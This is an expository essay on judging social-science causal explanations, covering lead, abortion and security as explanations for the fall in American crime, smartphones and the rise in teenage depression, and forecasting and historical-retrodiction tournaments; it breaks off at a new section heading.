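Suppose trials prove that new locks cut a house's risk of burglary by 40 per cent. If a tenth of a country's houses got new locks while burglaries fell by 50 per cent, the locks would account for 4 of those 50 percentage points, or 8 per cent of the fall.

### Why American crime fell

American crime rates rose for decades and then, in the early 1990s, began a steep fall that surprised criminologists. By 2014 the homicide rate was 54 per cent below its 1989 peak. The economist Steven Levitt credited the fall mainly to more police, more prisoners, the end of the crack cocaine epidemic and the legalisation of abortion in the 1970s. *Environmental Policy as Social Policy?* (Reyes, 2007) added the removal of lead from petrol.

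National figures can't separate these explanations, because all the supposed causes moved in the direction that would reduce crime, and there was only one fall to explain. Comparing cities or states helps only if researchers include all the likely causes at once. Baumer, in *An Empirical Assessment of the Contemporary Crime Trends Puzzle*, complained that most studies covered only a few. Studies of cities often included the size of the police force but rarely imprisonment. If the cities that hired more police also jailed more people, the estimated effect of police in such a study would include the effect of imprisonment. Baumer thought the research was too thin to show which causes mattered most, or even to show that nearly all of them had played some part.

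### Lead in petrol

The argument that lead explains the fall in American crime began with a close match between two graphs, one of crime and one of the lead burnt in the country's cars 23 years earlier (UnHerd, 2021). Rick Nevin made this comparison in 2000, and again for several countries in 2007. He attributed as much as 90 per cent of the fall in violent crime to the decline in lead.

Noticing that the curves match is induction, and concluding from the match that lead produced the crime is abduction. The match is weak support for that conclusion because each curve rises and falls only once, so decades of figures amount to little more than one comparison. A researcher who is free to choose the delay between them can also line up almost any two curves of that shape. Reyes objected that a single national series leaves no way to rule out confounders.

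Lead did have a plausible way of increasing crime. It is chemically similar to calcium, which the growing brain needs, and children absorb more of it than adults do. Children with more lead in their bodies tend to be more impulsive and score lower on intelligence tests, and impulsive people commit more crimes. Reyes multiplied published estimates for these links to get an elasticity, the percentage change in crime for each 1 per cent change in lead. The elasticity was 0.5 through attention disorders and 0.06 through intelligence, while a study of delinquency among inner-city youths gave 0.5 to 1. These estimates make the explanation credible, but they vary too widely to narrow down lead's share of the fall in crime much.

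Reyes then compared states. Petrol lost 99 per cent of its lead between 1975 and 1990, but exposure fell faster in some states than in others. Reyes matched each state's crime rate in each year from 1985 to 2002 to children's exposure to lead there two or three decades earlier. Violent crime fell more where exposure had fallen more, with an elasticity of about 0.8. This implied that removing lead from petrol had cut violent crime by 56 per cent between 1992 and 2002. Reyes found no significant effect on property crime, and the result for murder did not hold when the sample included New York and the District of Columbia.

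Reyes credited legal abortion with a further 29 per cent decline in violent crime. Together, the two effects would have cut violent crime by 69 per cent (1 − 0.44 × 0.71), but the FBI's violent crime rate fell by only about a third in that decade. Either something else was pushing violence up very strongly, or at least one estimate is too high.

Higney, Hanley and Moro (2022), in *The Lead-Crime Hypothesis*, pooled 542 estimates from 24 studies of lead and crime. They suspected publication bias, which arises when researchers or journals hold back unwelcome results. Suppose the true effect is 0.05, and five small studies find −0.15, −0.05, 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25. Their average is correct. If the two negative results go unpublished, the average of the other three is 0.15, three times the true effect.

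Large, precise studies vary less, so selection distorts them less. Higney and colleagues therefore fitted this equation:

estimate = θ + β × standard error

The standard error measures how imprecise an estimate is. If β is positive, less precise studies tend to report larger effects, which is what publication bias would produce. θ is the effect a perfectly precise study should find.

A writer defending the lead hypothesis on the blog Jabberwocking asked whether negative results might be missing because lead has a substantial effect. A real effect would make negative results rarer, but it would shift the estimates as a whole and would not by itself make imprecise studies report larger effects. The objection still has some force, because differences between the studies could also produce that pattern, and although β was positive in all the versions of this equation, its confidence interval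 excluded zero in only one. Higney and colleagues allowed for such differences by fitting more than a million versions of their model, with every workable combination of the studies' characteristics.

Higney (2023), in *Life Unleaded*, gives a final elasticity of 0.09, about a ninth of Reyes's figure. The median level of lead in American children's blood fell by 88 per cent between 1976 and 2009. With that elasticity, homicide would have fallen by about 8 per cent (0.09 × 88), roughly a seventh of the actual fall. Higney's published range is 7 to 28 per cent of the actual fall. Most of the decline therefore needs another explanation.

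Whether lead causes any crime at all is a separate question, and the evidence that it does comes from unusual cases where exposure changed for reasons unrelated to crime. Brookings' *New evidence that lead exposure increases crime* describes research on American cities with lead water pipes. Acidic water dissolves lead from pipes, so children in cities with both were exposed to much more lead than children in cities with only one. Cities with both also had much higher homicide rates twenty years later. A rival explanation would have to involve another factor found only where lead pipes and acidic water occur together.

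Among the seven studies that used designs of this kind, Higney and colleagues found an average partial correlation of 0.01, compared with 0.16 for all 24. A partial correlation measures how closely two things move together when others are held constant, not the number of crimes due to lead, so 0.01 doesn't mean the effect is negligible. But the gap between the two averages suggests that confounders inflated many of the simpler comparisons. The evidence that lead causes crime is much stronger than the evidence that it was the main cause of the fall.

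### Legal abortion

In 2001 Donohue and Levitt, in *The Impact of Legalized Abortion on Crime*, proposed that legal abortion had reduced crime by reducing the number of unwanted children, who are more likely to grow up to commit crimes. Crime began to fall about 18 years after legalisation. It fell earlier in the five states that had allowed abortion in 1970 than in the rest of the country, where it became legal in 1973, and it fell further in states with high abortion rates. Donohue and Levitt credited abortion with as much as half of the decline.

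High-abortion states such as New York differ from low-abortion states such as Utah in countless ways. Donohue and Levitt's most convincing test avoided this problem by comparing people of different ages in the same state and year. If abortion was rising in Illinois in the late 1970s, then 15-year-olds there in 1995 should have had fewer arrests than 16-year-olds, after allowing for the usual effect of age. In simplified form, the model was:

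log(arrests) = β × abortion rate before birth + state-and-age effects + age-and-year effects + state-and-year effects + error

The state-and-year effects control for everything that affected all young people in a state in a given year, including policing, the economy and crack. But Foote and Goetz (2007), in *The Impact of Legalized Abortion on Crime*, found that a coding mistake had left these effects out. Including them more than halved the estimated effect of abortion on both property and violent crime.

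Foote and Goetz also objected that the model used total arrests, not arrests per person. A year with many births has a lower ratio of abortions to births, and it later produces more arrests simply because there are more young people to arrest. The ratio and the number of arrests would therefore move in opposite directions even if abortion had no effect on anyone's character. When Foote and Goetz used arrests per person, the estimated effect fell to essentially zero.

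Donohue and Levitt answered that errors in the abortion figures, such as counting abortions by the state where they took place and not by the woman's home state, would hide a real effect. With better figures, an effect reappeared for violent crime but not for property crime, though Foote and Goetz calculated that the effect on violent crime was not statistically significant.

Foote and Goetz found another weakness in the comparisons between states. States with high abortion rates already had much higher crime between 1970 and 1984, before anyone born after legalisation was old enough to affect crime rates. Differences in abortion rates accounted statistically for 62 per cent of the variation in violent crime between states in those years, although they could not have caused it. If whatever made New York more violent than Utah later weakened, crime would have fallen more in New York, and the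 model would have counted the difference as an effect of abortion. When Foote and Goetz allowed for each state's earlier crime level and regional trends, the estimated effects fell by 42 to 77 per cent and were no longer statistically significant.

Donohue and Levitt predicted in their 2001 paper that abortion would go on reducing crime by about 1 per cent a year for two decades. They tested this in *The Impact of Legalized Abortion on Crime over the Last Two Decades* (2020) by applying their original methods to 17 years of new data. By their account, all seven analyses gave results at least as strong as before. Over the whole period, violent crime fell by 62 per cent in high-abortion states and rose by 3 per cent in low-abortion states.

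This success makes it less likely that the original pattern was a fluke or that they had fitted their story to it, but it is much weaker evidence against a confounder. If some lasting difference between New York and Utah produced the pattern before 1997, it would probably have continued to do so afterwards, and the same comparison would have succeeded again. Fisher made the same objection to repeated studies of smoking. Only comparing age groups within a state addresses this problem, and researchers still dispute how to do that.

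According to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Did legalized abortion cut U.S. crime rates?* (2019), the abortion rate fell from 29 per 1,000 women in 1980 to about 12 in 2015. By the original reasoning, this decline should eventually have put upward pressure on property crime, but property crime fell even where abortion declined. Donohue and Levitt suggested that fewer women were having unwanted pregnancies. That may be true, but they added this explanation after the data conflicted with their theory, so it needs evidence of its own.

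They nevertheless credited abortion with 45 per cent of the fall in crime since the early 1990s. Gelman's *Abortion crime controversy update* (2024) quotes them as writing that if their paper was wrong, there was "no viable explanation" for the fall. The comparisons between states and ages are inductive, but this claim is abductive, and it depends on the rival explanations being as weak as they say. Gelman doubted that a large social trend needs a single explanation. Donohue replied that no other account of the otherwise unexplained part of the fall had comparable evidence behind it. That reply defends abortion as the best available explanation, which may still not be the true one.

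### Falling crime in other countries

Crime also fell outside the United States. Tseloni, Mailley and colleagues (2010) estimated that between 1995 and 2004 theft from cars fell internationally by an average of 77 per cent, burglary by 26 per cent and assault by 21 per cent. In *The Great American Crime Decline* (2006), the legal scholar Franklin Zimring reported that Canadian crime fell at about the same time as American crime and in much the same pattern, although Canada had not expanded its prisons and police as the United States had.

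Prisons and police may still have had an effect. Suppose burglary fell by 50 per cent in America and by 35 per cent in similar countries. Purely American causes could easily account for the extra 15 points, but they could account for the other 35 only if a different cause happened to produce the same fall abroad at the same time. The comparison is therefore better evidence of how much a cause probably contributed than of whether it contributed at all.

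The lead hypothesis fits the international comparison fairly well. Other countries also removed lead from petrol, on different dates, and defenders of the hypothesis point out that crime peaked in different years accordingly. The abortion hypothesis is harder to judge. The criminologists Graham Farrell and Nick Tilley object that the 1973 ruling applied only to the United States, but this does not settle the question, because Britain had legalised most abortions in 1967. Their stronger objection is that American burglary began to fall around 1980, when the first children born after the ruling were about seven.

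Farrell and Tilley favour improved security as an explanation for the fall in crime. In *Why the Crime Drop?* (2014), Farrell, Tilley and Tseloni applied four tests to 17 explanations, including whether each could explain the fall in other countries, and only improved security passed all four. *Five tests for a theory of the crime drop* reports a similar exercise, in which the strong economy failed all five tests, rising imprisonment failed four, legal abortion three and childhood lead two.

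The tests are useful, but people who already favoured the security explanation chose them and judged the results. Pass-or-fail tests are also crude when several causes may each have contributed something. Rising imprisonment cannot explain why car theft fell in countries that did not lock up more people, but it may still have reduced robbery in Texas.

The best evidence that security explains the fall in crime is about particular crimes. Electronic immobilisers reduced car theft in several countries, and deadlocks reduced break-ins. These inductive findings show that security can reduce the crimes it targets. Farrell and Tilley then infer abductively that, with easy thefts gone, fewer teenagers began a life of crime, so violence fell too. Their explanation of the fall in murder depends entirely on this inference, which the immobiliser figures don't test.

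Doleac (2024) reports that homicides and shootings jumped in 2020, stayed high for two years, and by late 2023 had returned to earlier levels in most places. Lead and abortion act through people's childhoods, so their effects change gradually as one generation replaces another, and they cannot have caused a sudden rise and its reversal within four years. Evidently, something that acts much faster can change the murder rate substantially, which is a reason for caution about all the slow causes.

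### Phones and teenage distress

The share of American girls aged 12 to 17 who had had a major depressive episode in the past year rose from 12.1 per cent in 2011 to 23 per cent in 2019, according to the government's National Survey on Drug Use and Health. Among boys it rose from 4.5 to 8.8 per cent. The Pew Research Center found that the share of American teenagers with a smartphone rose from 23 per cent in 2011 to 73 per cent in 2015.

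The psychologist Jean Twenge connected the two trends in *iGen* (2017), and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt built a broad causal explanation around them in *The Anxious Generation* (2024). Haidt argues that childhood moved from face-to-face play to the phone between 2010 and 2015. In his account, teenagers slept less, saw their friends less, found it harder to concentrate and kept returning to apps designed to hold their attention. He argues that girls suffered more because they spent more time on social media, where they compared themselves with others.

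Haidt and Twenge rely heavily on eliminating rival explanations. The 2008 financial crisis does not fit the timing, since American unemployment was falling while teenage depression rose. Fear of school shootings might fit the American dates, especially after the killings at Sandy Hook in December 2012, but it cannot explain why teenagers in Britain, Canada and Australia also became more distressed. Haidt concludes that only phones and social media fit both the timing and the spread across countries.

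*Worldwide Increases in Adolescent Loneliness* (2021), by Twenge, Haidt and colleagues, used surveys of about a million 15- and 16-year-olds. Loneliness at school rose between 2012 and 2018 in 36 of 37 countries, and it was higher when more teenagers had smartphones and spent more time online. Unemployment and income inequality did not predict it in the same way. We can infer the widespread rise from the surveys by induction, but attributing it to phones requires abduction.

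Haidt's argument is better than the first version of the lead story, because smartphones arrived on a known date and he did not need to choose a delay of 23 years. But it too matches one rising curve to another, and anything else that spread across rich countries after 2010 would match about as well. The 37 countries are also not independent tests, because their teenagers watch many of the same programmes, follow the same news and may have learned the same new ways of talking about their feelings. None of the listed rivals fits, which is a reason to favour phones over them, but the true explanation may not be among those considered.

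### Small correlations and awkward countries

In a 2024 review of Haidt's book in *Nature*, the psychologist Candice Odgers wrote that hundreds of researchers, including her, had searched for the large effects he described and had found no effects, small effects or mixed results. Where heavy use and depression did go together, she thought the more likely explanation was often that unhappy teenagers use social media more or use it differently.

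The best-known small correlation is in Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski's *The Association Between Adolescent Well-Being and Digital Technology Use* (2019). They analysed surveys of 355,358 adolescents in thousands of defensible ways, to avoid choosing one analysis because its result was flattering. Digital technology use was associated with lower well-being but accounted for at most 0.4 per cent of the variation in it. Regularly eating potatoes had nearly as negative an association with well-being.

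The share of variation an association accounts for is the square of its correlation, so 0.4 per cent of the variation corresponds to a correlation of about 0.06. Twenge and Haidt objected that Orben and Przybylski had combined television and computers with social media, and boys with girls. For girls and social media alone, they estimated a correlation nearer to 0.2, which would account for 4 per cent of the variation.

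Neither figure measures how much of the rise in depression phones caused. Suppose every teenager in a country got a phone in 2012, used it for three hours a day, and became unhappier as a result. Within any one year, use and unhappiness would be uncorrelated, because everyone's use would be the same, yet phones would account for the entire rise. A milder version of this may have happened. A girl without a phone can still lose out if all her friends are on theirs, and comparing her with those friends would miss that loss.

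The arithmetic is less favourable to Haidt if phones affect only heavy users. If heavy use doubles a girl's risk of depression and the share of heavy users rose from zero to 30 per cent, the depression rate would rise by 30 per cent. The American rate for girls rose by 90 per cent, so heavy use would account for a third of the increase, even if none of the association were due to unhappy girls choosing to spend longer online.

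The pattern is not the same in every country. Vuorre and Przybylski (2023) compared the spread of Facebook with the well-being of nearly a million people in 72 countries between 2008 and 2019, and found no evidence that well-being fell as Facebook spread. Their data cover mostly adults, and measure life satisfaction and emotions more than depression, so the study is a weak test of what happened to 14-year-old girls. It is a better test of the broader claim that social media makes whole populations miserable.

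### Changes in measurement

Part of the rise in recorded distress may come from changes in how it is detected and recorded. Adriana Corredor-Waldron and Janet Currie studied hospital visits related to suicide in New Jersey between 2008 and 2019. In 2011 the federal government recommended yearly screening of adolescent girls for depression, and from October 2015 hospitals had to record whether an injury was self-inflicted. Recorded visits by young people jumped after each change. Corredor-Waldron and Currie concluded that these changes, rather than a surge in suicidal behaviour, explained much of the increase.

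The psychologists Lucy Foulkes and Jack Andrews (2023) suggested a related possibility called prevalence inflation. Campaigns to raise awareness of mental health may lead some teenagers to describe ordinary sadness as a disorder, and treating it as a disorder may then make it worse. This explanation would fit the timing of the rise in distress and, since such campaigns ran in many countries, some of its spread. The financial crisis and school shootings therefore do not represent all the rival explanations.

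At least some of the deterioration was real. Changes in hospital records cannot explain answers to anonymous surveys that kept the same questions, and neither screening nor awareness easily explains a rise in suicides. Sally Curtin and Melonie Heron (2019), of the US National Center for Health Statistics, reported that the suicide rate among Americans aged 10 to 14 nearly tripled between 2007 and 2017, from 0.9 to 2.5 per 100,000. But the rate began to climb after 2007, several years before most children of that age had smartphones, which complicates Haidt's account.

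### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college over the next two years. In *Social Media and Mental Health*, the economists Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) used this spread as a natural experiment. They combined the dates on which Facebook reached 775 colleges with survey data on students' mental health going back to 2000. If students' mental health worsened at each college after Facebook arrived, but not at colleges that did not yet have it, a national trend could not be the reason.

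Students' mental health worsened by 0.085 standard deviations on an index of symptoms, about 22 per cent of the effect of losing a job. Severe depression rose by 7 per cent from its earlier level, and anxiety disorders by 20 per cent. The effect was larger among students likely to compare themselves unfavourably with others, such as those living off campus, which supports one part of Haidt's explanation.

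Braghieri and colleagues also roughly estimated that the arrival of Facebook could account for about 24 per cent of the increase in severe depression among college students over two decades. This estimate is much less secure than their first result because it assumes that the effect lasted for years and was similar at colleges and in periods they had not observed. The study also covered college students who mostly used Facebook on computers, not teenagers with phones, and for most of the period the site had no feed chosen by algorithms.

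Evidence from Spain comes closer to supporting Haidt's claim. Esther Arenas-Arroyo and colleagues compared provinces that got fast fibre-optic internet at different times. They found that after it arrived, hospital cases of mental and behavioural problems rose among girls aged 15 to 19, with no clear effect on boys. But fibre brings much more than social media into a home, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of social media.

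### Paying people to stop

Randomised experiments remove the problem of unhappy people choosing to use social media more. Hunt Allcott and colleagues (2020), in *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, recruited 2,743 Facebook users and paid a random group to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 American elections. The group gained about an hour of free time a day, and their well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations.

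In 2025, Allcott, Matthew Gentzkow and many colleagues reported a much larger test, run with about 35,000 people before the 2020 election. Those who gave up Facebook for six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better on an index of happiness, depression and anxiety than those who gave it up for one week. The gain for Instagram was 0.041. An exploratory analysis suggested that the Instagram gain came from women under 25 and the Facebook gain from people over 35.

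Other experiments have found effects of different sizes. Christopher Ferguson pooled 27 of them in 2024 and found an average effect of 0.088 standard deviations, not significantly different from zero. Haidt and his colleague Zach Rausch replied that Ferguson had mixed experiments lasting weeks with experiments lasting a day or so, when heavy users may feel worse because they miss their phones. Noah Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked 467 people to block the internet on their phones, but not calls or texts, for two weeks, and found an improvement in depressive symptoms larger than the usual effect of antidepressants. The participants had volunteered to cut down and knew what the experiment was testing, so their hopes may explain some of the improvement.

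To compare these effects with the trend, one can treat depression as the upper end of a bell curve of distress. Raising the share of depressed girls from 12.1 to 23 per cent requires shifting the whole curve by about 0.43 standard deviations, so an effect of 0.04 to 0.09 is between a tenth and a fifth of the rise. This is a rough guide because most of the participants were adults, a few weeks may not undo years of use, and a person who quits Instagram alone still has friends on it. The last of these could make the true share considerably larger. The experiments show that social media does some harm, on average, to some of its users, but they can't show what would happen if a whole year group left.

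### The newest evidence

Two large longitudinal studies disagree about whether social media use comes before distress. Jason Nagata and colleagues (2025) tracked nearly 12,000 American children from about the age of nine. When a child used social media more than their own average, their depressive symptoms tended to be higher a year later, whereas a rise in symptoms did not predict more use. That counts against Odgers's explanation that unhappy teenagers go online more. But in January 2026 a University of Manchester team that followed 25,000 pupils aged 11 to 14 over three school years reported that heavier social media use did not predict more anxiety or depression the next year, in girls or boys. Both studies are inductive, and neither rules out that something else, such as falling out with friends, changed both use and mood.

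School phone restrictions have shown little effect so far. Victoria Goodyear and colleagues (2025) compared 1,227 pupils at 30 English schools and found no difference in mental well-being between schools that restricted phones and those that allowed them. Pupils at the restrictive schools did not spend significantly less time on their phones over the whole day, so the comparison is better evidence about school rules than about the effects of phone use.

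The trend has also reversed. In the American survey, the share of all 12- to 17-year-olds who had a major depressive episode fell from 20.8 per cent in 2021 to 15.4 per cent in 2024, even though teenagers kept their phones. Part of the fall is presumably recovery from the pandemic. As with the homicide rate after 2020, the fall shows that something other than the favoured slow-acting cause can shift the figures by several points in a few years.

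Australia is now testing the effects of a nationwide restriction, which experiments on individuals cannot do. Since 10 December 2025, the largest social media platforms have had to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts, or risk fines of up to A$49.5 million. By mid-January 2026 the country's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, reported that platforms had removed access to about 4.7 million accounts. This is not a count of children, since many had several accounts, and it measures the companies' compliance rather than any change in children's mood.

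The regulator's evaluation follows children and their parents for at least two years. Comparing 15-year-olds with 16-year-olds would show whether the rule changed anything for those it covers, but it would miss part of the effect because the two groups share friends. Comparing Australia with New Zealand would include the effect on whole friendship groups, but it relies on only two countries, which may diverge for other reasons. If distress did fall, the size of the fall would measure what removing social media achieves in 2026. It would equal social media's share of the rise since 2011 only if removing social media undoes all the harm it caused.

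## Tests against unseen evidence: forecasts, retrodictions and repeated analyses

Donohue and Levitt could check their theory of abortion and crime against 17 years of figures that did not exist when they first published it. Most people who explain social change never face such a test. To judge how far to trust them, researchers have asked many experts about facts the experts did not yet know and later checked their answers.

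### Hedgehogs and foxes

The psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting experts' forecasts in the mid-1980s. According to Tschoegl and Armstrong (2007), *Review of Philip E. Tetlock, Expert political judgment*, he recruited 284 people whose work included commenting or advising on political and economic trends, and asked them how probable various developments were, both inside and outside their own fields. Many questions offered three outcomes: things would get better, stay the same or get worse. By 2003 he had 82,361 forecasts. Other accounts give about 28,000, probably because they count the three probabilities on one question as a single forecast.

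Dan Gardner and Tetlock reported in Cato Unbound's *About this Issue* (2011) that the average expert forecast only slightly better than someone who assigned every outcome the same probability. Predicting that recent trends would continue worked slightly better than relying on the average expert, and formal statistical models did best. The better forecasters did not differ from the worse in political views, qualifications or access to secret information.

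The accuracy of the experts' forecasts was related to their style of thinking. Tetlock divided them into "hedgehogs" and "foxes", labels he borrowed from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. Hedgehogs explained most things by one big idea, such as the power of free markets, and were readier to call an outcome certain or impossible. Foxes combined ideas from many sources and doubted themselves more. The foxes did modestly better than random guessing, while the hedgehogs did worse.

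Overconfidence alone can make an informed person score worse than a guesser. Suppose a hedgehog always gives a favourite outcome 90 per cent and the other two 5 per cent each, and the favourite comes true 60 per cent of the time, nearly twice as often as chance would predict. Each forecast's score is the sum of the Brier penalties on its three probabilities. The hedgehog's penalty is 0.015 when right and 1.715 when wrong, which averages 0.695. A guesser who gives each outcome a one-in-three chance always gets 0.667. If the hedgehog had said 60, 20 and 20 per cent, the average would have been 0.56. In Knowledge at Wharton's interview *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock said that events real experts were 90 per cent sure of happened about 70 per cent of the time.

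People who write broad causal narratives are often hedgehogs, since a story that traces a whole period to one cause is easier to write and to sell. Tetlock thinks broadcasters also prefer confident pundits, so the public probably hears most from the people with the worst records. When hedgehogs were wrong, some said the predicted event had almost happened, or had not happened yet. Lakatos objected to the same kind of defence in failing research programmes.

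Tetlock did, however, get more foxes than hedgehogs to give probabilities that added up to more than 1, the same mistake made by the community-spirit theorist who expected every possible result. The hedgehogs' errors also largely cancelled out, so their average forecast differed little from the foxes' average. Someone who consults several hedgehogs with opposite obsessions may do quite well.

The experts' record is also not as bad as its reputation. Collins, in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, reports the economist Bryan Caplan's objection that a short list of sensible answers helps random guessing. Experts get no credit for knowing that national income will not grow by a million per cent next year, because that answer is not on the list. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, reject the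 popular summary that experts did no better than dart-throwing chimpanzees.

Tetlock and colleagues also scored forecasts that experts had made in 1988 and 1997 about which countries would declare that they had nuclear weapons and, in 1997 only, which borders would change. The forecasts covered the next 5, 10 and 25 years. Specialists beat non-specialists on nuclear weapons but not on borders, perhaps because a bomb takes years of preparation that an informed observer can follow. According to the commentary *Prediction in international relations is hard sometimes*, the forecasters classified more than 90 per cent of cases correctly. However, always predicting no change would have been right 75 to 95 per cent of the time, because Tetlock and colleagues had chosen subjects in which between 5 and 25 per cent of cases changed over 25 years. The samples were small and the forecasters had little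 time to think.

### Social scientists in the first year of the pandemic

Tetlock mostly asked about political events and economic indicators. In *Insights into the accuracy of social scientists' forecasts of societal change*, the Forecasting Collaborative (2023) asked about slow shifts in a population's attitudes and moods, which are closer to the subject of most broad narratives. In its first tournament, 86 teams of scientists received 39 months of American data on up to 12 measures, including life satisfaction, political polarisation and racial bias. They forecast those measures for each month from May 2020 to April 2021. A comparison group of 802 ordinary Americans, recruited online, received the same data.

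Across all 12 measures, the scientists were not significantly more accurate than the public. They did better on life satisfaction, polarisation and two measures of bias about gender and careers, and no better on the other eight. The Collaborative also compared them with three mechanical methods: the historical average, a random walk and a straight trend line. The scientists beat all three on only one measure. In November 2020, 120 teams forecast the next six months using half a year of pandemic data, and they beat all three methods on five measures. Teams that had published on a subject forecast it slightly better. A team's confidence was unrelated to its accuracy.

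About half the teams relied only on theory or intuition, and the rest modelled the data. In the first tournament, forecasts that used the data were significantly better than the public's, but forecasts from theory alone were not. Forecasts from theory alone did not beat the data-based forecasts on any measure in either tournament. Teams chose their own methods, so the better forecasters may have preferred data. Still, the comparison supports induction, since extending the earlier figures worked better than reasoning from an account of what drives them.

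The pandemic made forecasting unusually hard. Many measures jumped in its first months and then drifted back, so forecasts for the first six months were worse than forecasts for the next six. Attitudes to African Americans were among the hardest to predict, and a police officer killed George Floyd in Minneapolis just as the forecasting period began. The Collaborative tentatively suggests that the protests after his death changed those attitudes. Even a scientist with a correct theory of racial attitudes could not have foreseen the killing.

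### Must a correct explanation predict?

That example supports a general objection to judging explanations by forecasts. A doctor who diagnoses paresis knows that the patient had syphilis, but should not predict paresis in a patient with syphilis, because most never develop it. In 1993, the psychologist Robyn Dawes described a "basic asymmetry" of this kind between predicting the future and understanding the past.

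Suppose that 90 of 200 states lost a war in some century and that 10 states collapsed, nine of them after a defeat. A historian looking back would find that 90 per cent of the collapses followed a defeat, but only 10 per cent of the defeated states collapsed. Defeat may still be an important cause, since only 0.9 per cent of the undefeated states collapsed. A forecaster who knew these risks in advance would have been right to say that any particular defeated state would probably survive.

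Tetlock accepts much of the objection. In *Tracking Forecasting Accuracy of Geopolitical Schools of Thought* (2024), he writes that the forecasting record of a scholar of international relations is little help in judging whether the scholar's theory is true. It does show how far to trust the scholar's claims about what a policy will achieve. So the hedgehogs' poor record is a good reason to ignore their certainty, but it is not evidence that each of their theories is false.

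An author can abuse this defence, because an explanation said to be correct but unable to predict anything can be tested only by its agreement with known facts. The explanation in the invented example does predict that defeated states will collapse more often than others, and anyone can check this against another century. Jake Hofman, Amit Sharma and Duncan Watts argued in *Science* in 2017 that social scientists had long sought appealing causal stories while neglecting how well they predict. They wanted researchers to judge explanations partly by prediction, and to work out how predictable each kind of social outcome can be. If chance settles nine-tenths of an outcome, no explanation can do better than predict the remaining tenth. Gill and colleagues cite both Dawes and Hofman's group on another danger, overfitting, in which an explanation follows the past so closely that it fails in new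 cases.

The philosopher Carol Cleland argued more positively in 2002 that an event usually leaves many traces, and that a small share of them is enough to establish that it happened, whereas a forecaster needs to know nearly all the conditions that will produce it. Her main example is the asteroid that struck the earth about 66 million years ago. Geologists inferred the impact from quartz grains deformed by enormous pressure and from a thin layer of clay rich in iridium, a metal that is rare in the earth's crust and more common in asteroids. No one could have predicted the impact from the older rocks. But once geologists had the hypothesis, they could state what rock of the same age elsewhere should contain, and then check.

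Historians have the same advantage over people living at the time. Risi, Sharma and colleagues tested a closely related claim in *Predicting History* by applying machine learning to large digitised archives. They found that people who call an event historic while it is happening are likely to be wrong, and that many events historians later consider important attracted little notice at the time.

Cleland's argument works best for showing whether something happened. The traces of a social change can firmly establish its events but leave its causes in dispute. A change in policy, for example, may leave hundreds of documents, but they may not show whether the government would have acted the same way if the economy had been healthier. People also destroy and falsify records, and write down what they want others to believe, a problem geologists do not face with rocks.

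Even so, a retrodiction is a fairer test of an explanation than a forecast. The Forecasting Collaborative makes this point when explaining why it chose to test predictions about the future. People who predict unknown facts about the past already know about many other events, including the wars and financial crashes that ruin forecasts. Their success therefore depends more on how well they understand the connections between events.

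### What unopened archives will show

Gill and colleagues, including Tetlock, proposed in the *American Historical Review* in December 2025 that historians publish their predictions before opening an archive. They argue that historians already predict the contents of unseen sources without admitting it. For example, at least one historian concluded that Britain's large First World War debts to the United States stopped mattering in 1940, when Winston Churchill and Franklin Roosevelt formed a close relationship. He had no direct evidence for this, so he was in effect predicting what further records would show. Gill's later research in archives on both sides of the Atlantic found that the debts, which Britain still has not paid, went on causing diplomatic trouble for decades. This is a single case, picked out by the scholar who overturned the claim, so it can't tell us how often historians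 guess wrong, but it does show that such guesses can be tested.

The simplest of the four methods Gill and colleagues describe is to list specific predictions in a paragraph or appendix of an article. Their model is a 2000 article by Randall Schweller and William Wohlforth, who explained the Soviet Union's retreat at the end of the Cold War mainly by its declining power relative to its rivals. They listed what further releases from the archives should show if they were right. Publishing such a list takes little effort, but it tests the explanation only when somebody checks the predictions against the new evidence, which Gill and colleagues do not do for this article.

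Publishing the predictions halfway through a project, before the main research, is a stricter test because the historian who made them then has to face the result. The test depends on the historian not having already looked at the files.

The third approach needs no cooperation from the author. Scholars can search published books for claims that went beyond the evidence of the time and compare them with what has since come to light. The opening of the Soviet archives in the 1990s makes a great many such comparisons possible. Eric Hobsbawm, a Marxist historian, thought that scholars would have to discard "an enormous mass of the literature" written before then. Gill and colleagues would rather score the claims in that literature, including Hobsbawm's own. However, older authors seldom said how sure they were, and a vague claim is easy to defend afterwards. Anyone who searches for failed predictions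 will also tend to find them, so scholars need a rule for choosing which claims to count.

Finally, they propose tournaments. The organisers would collect recently released documents, tell the participants about the context, and ask them to predict the documents' contents. Everyone would answer the same questions, so the organisers could compare historians with other readers, or Marxists with their critics. Only a tournament would produce enough answers, under the same conditions, to show which kinds of reasoning work.

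Historians can't test an explanation against unseen evidence if that evidence never appears, because a war destroyed the records or nobody wrote anything down. But they can often tell when new evidence is coming. Britain's National Archives keeps many government files closed for twenty years, and scholars tend to know which files are closed but not what they contain.

How strongly a successful retrodiction supports an explanation over a rival depends on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence under the explanation divided by its probability under the rival. Suppose a certain set of minutes has an 80 per cent probability of dwelling on the cost of the army if Soviet decline changed the leaders' minds, and a 60 per cent probability if new ideas did, since reformers worry about money too. Finding such minutes then multiplies the odds in favour of decline by only 1.3. Gill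 and colleagues therefore suggest that scholars with opposing interpretations agree beforehand on which findings would support which interpretation. Without that agreement, an author could list many correct predictions that every rival would also have made.

Gill and colleagues planned a pilot that would identify and check up to 300 retrodictions about human rights, nuclear proliferation and sovereign debt, partly through tournaments. No results have been found from the pilot or from any tournament on historical documents held in 2026. Tetlock's *Vita*, which runs into 2026, lists the proposal but no results. Futurescape's *The tournament*, on a contest at the University of Waterloo, mentions some "retrocasts" about the economy and public health, but these concerned statistics that were released late. Nobody has yet shown whether foxes predict the past better than hedgehogs, or whether historians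 predict it better than other people.

### Seventy-three analyses of the same data

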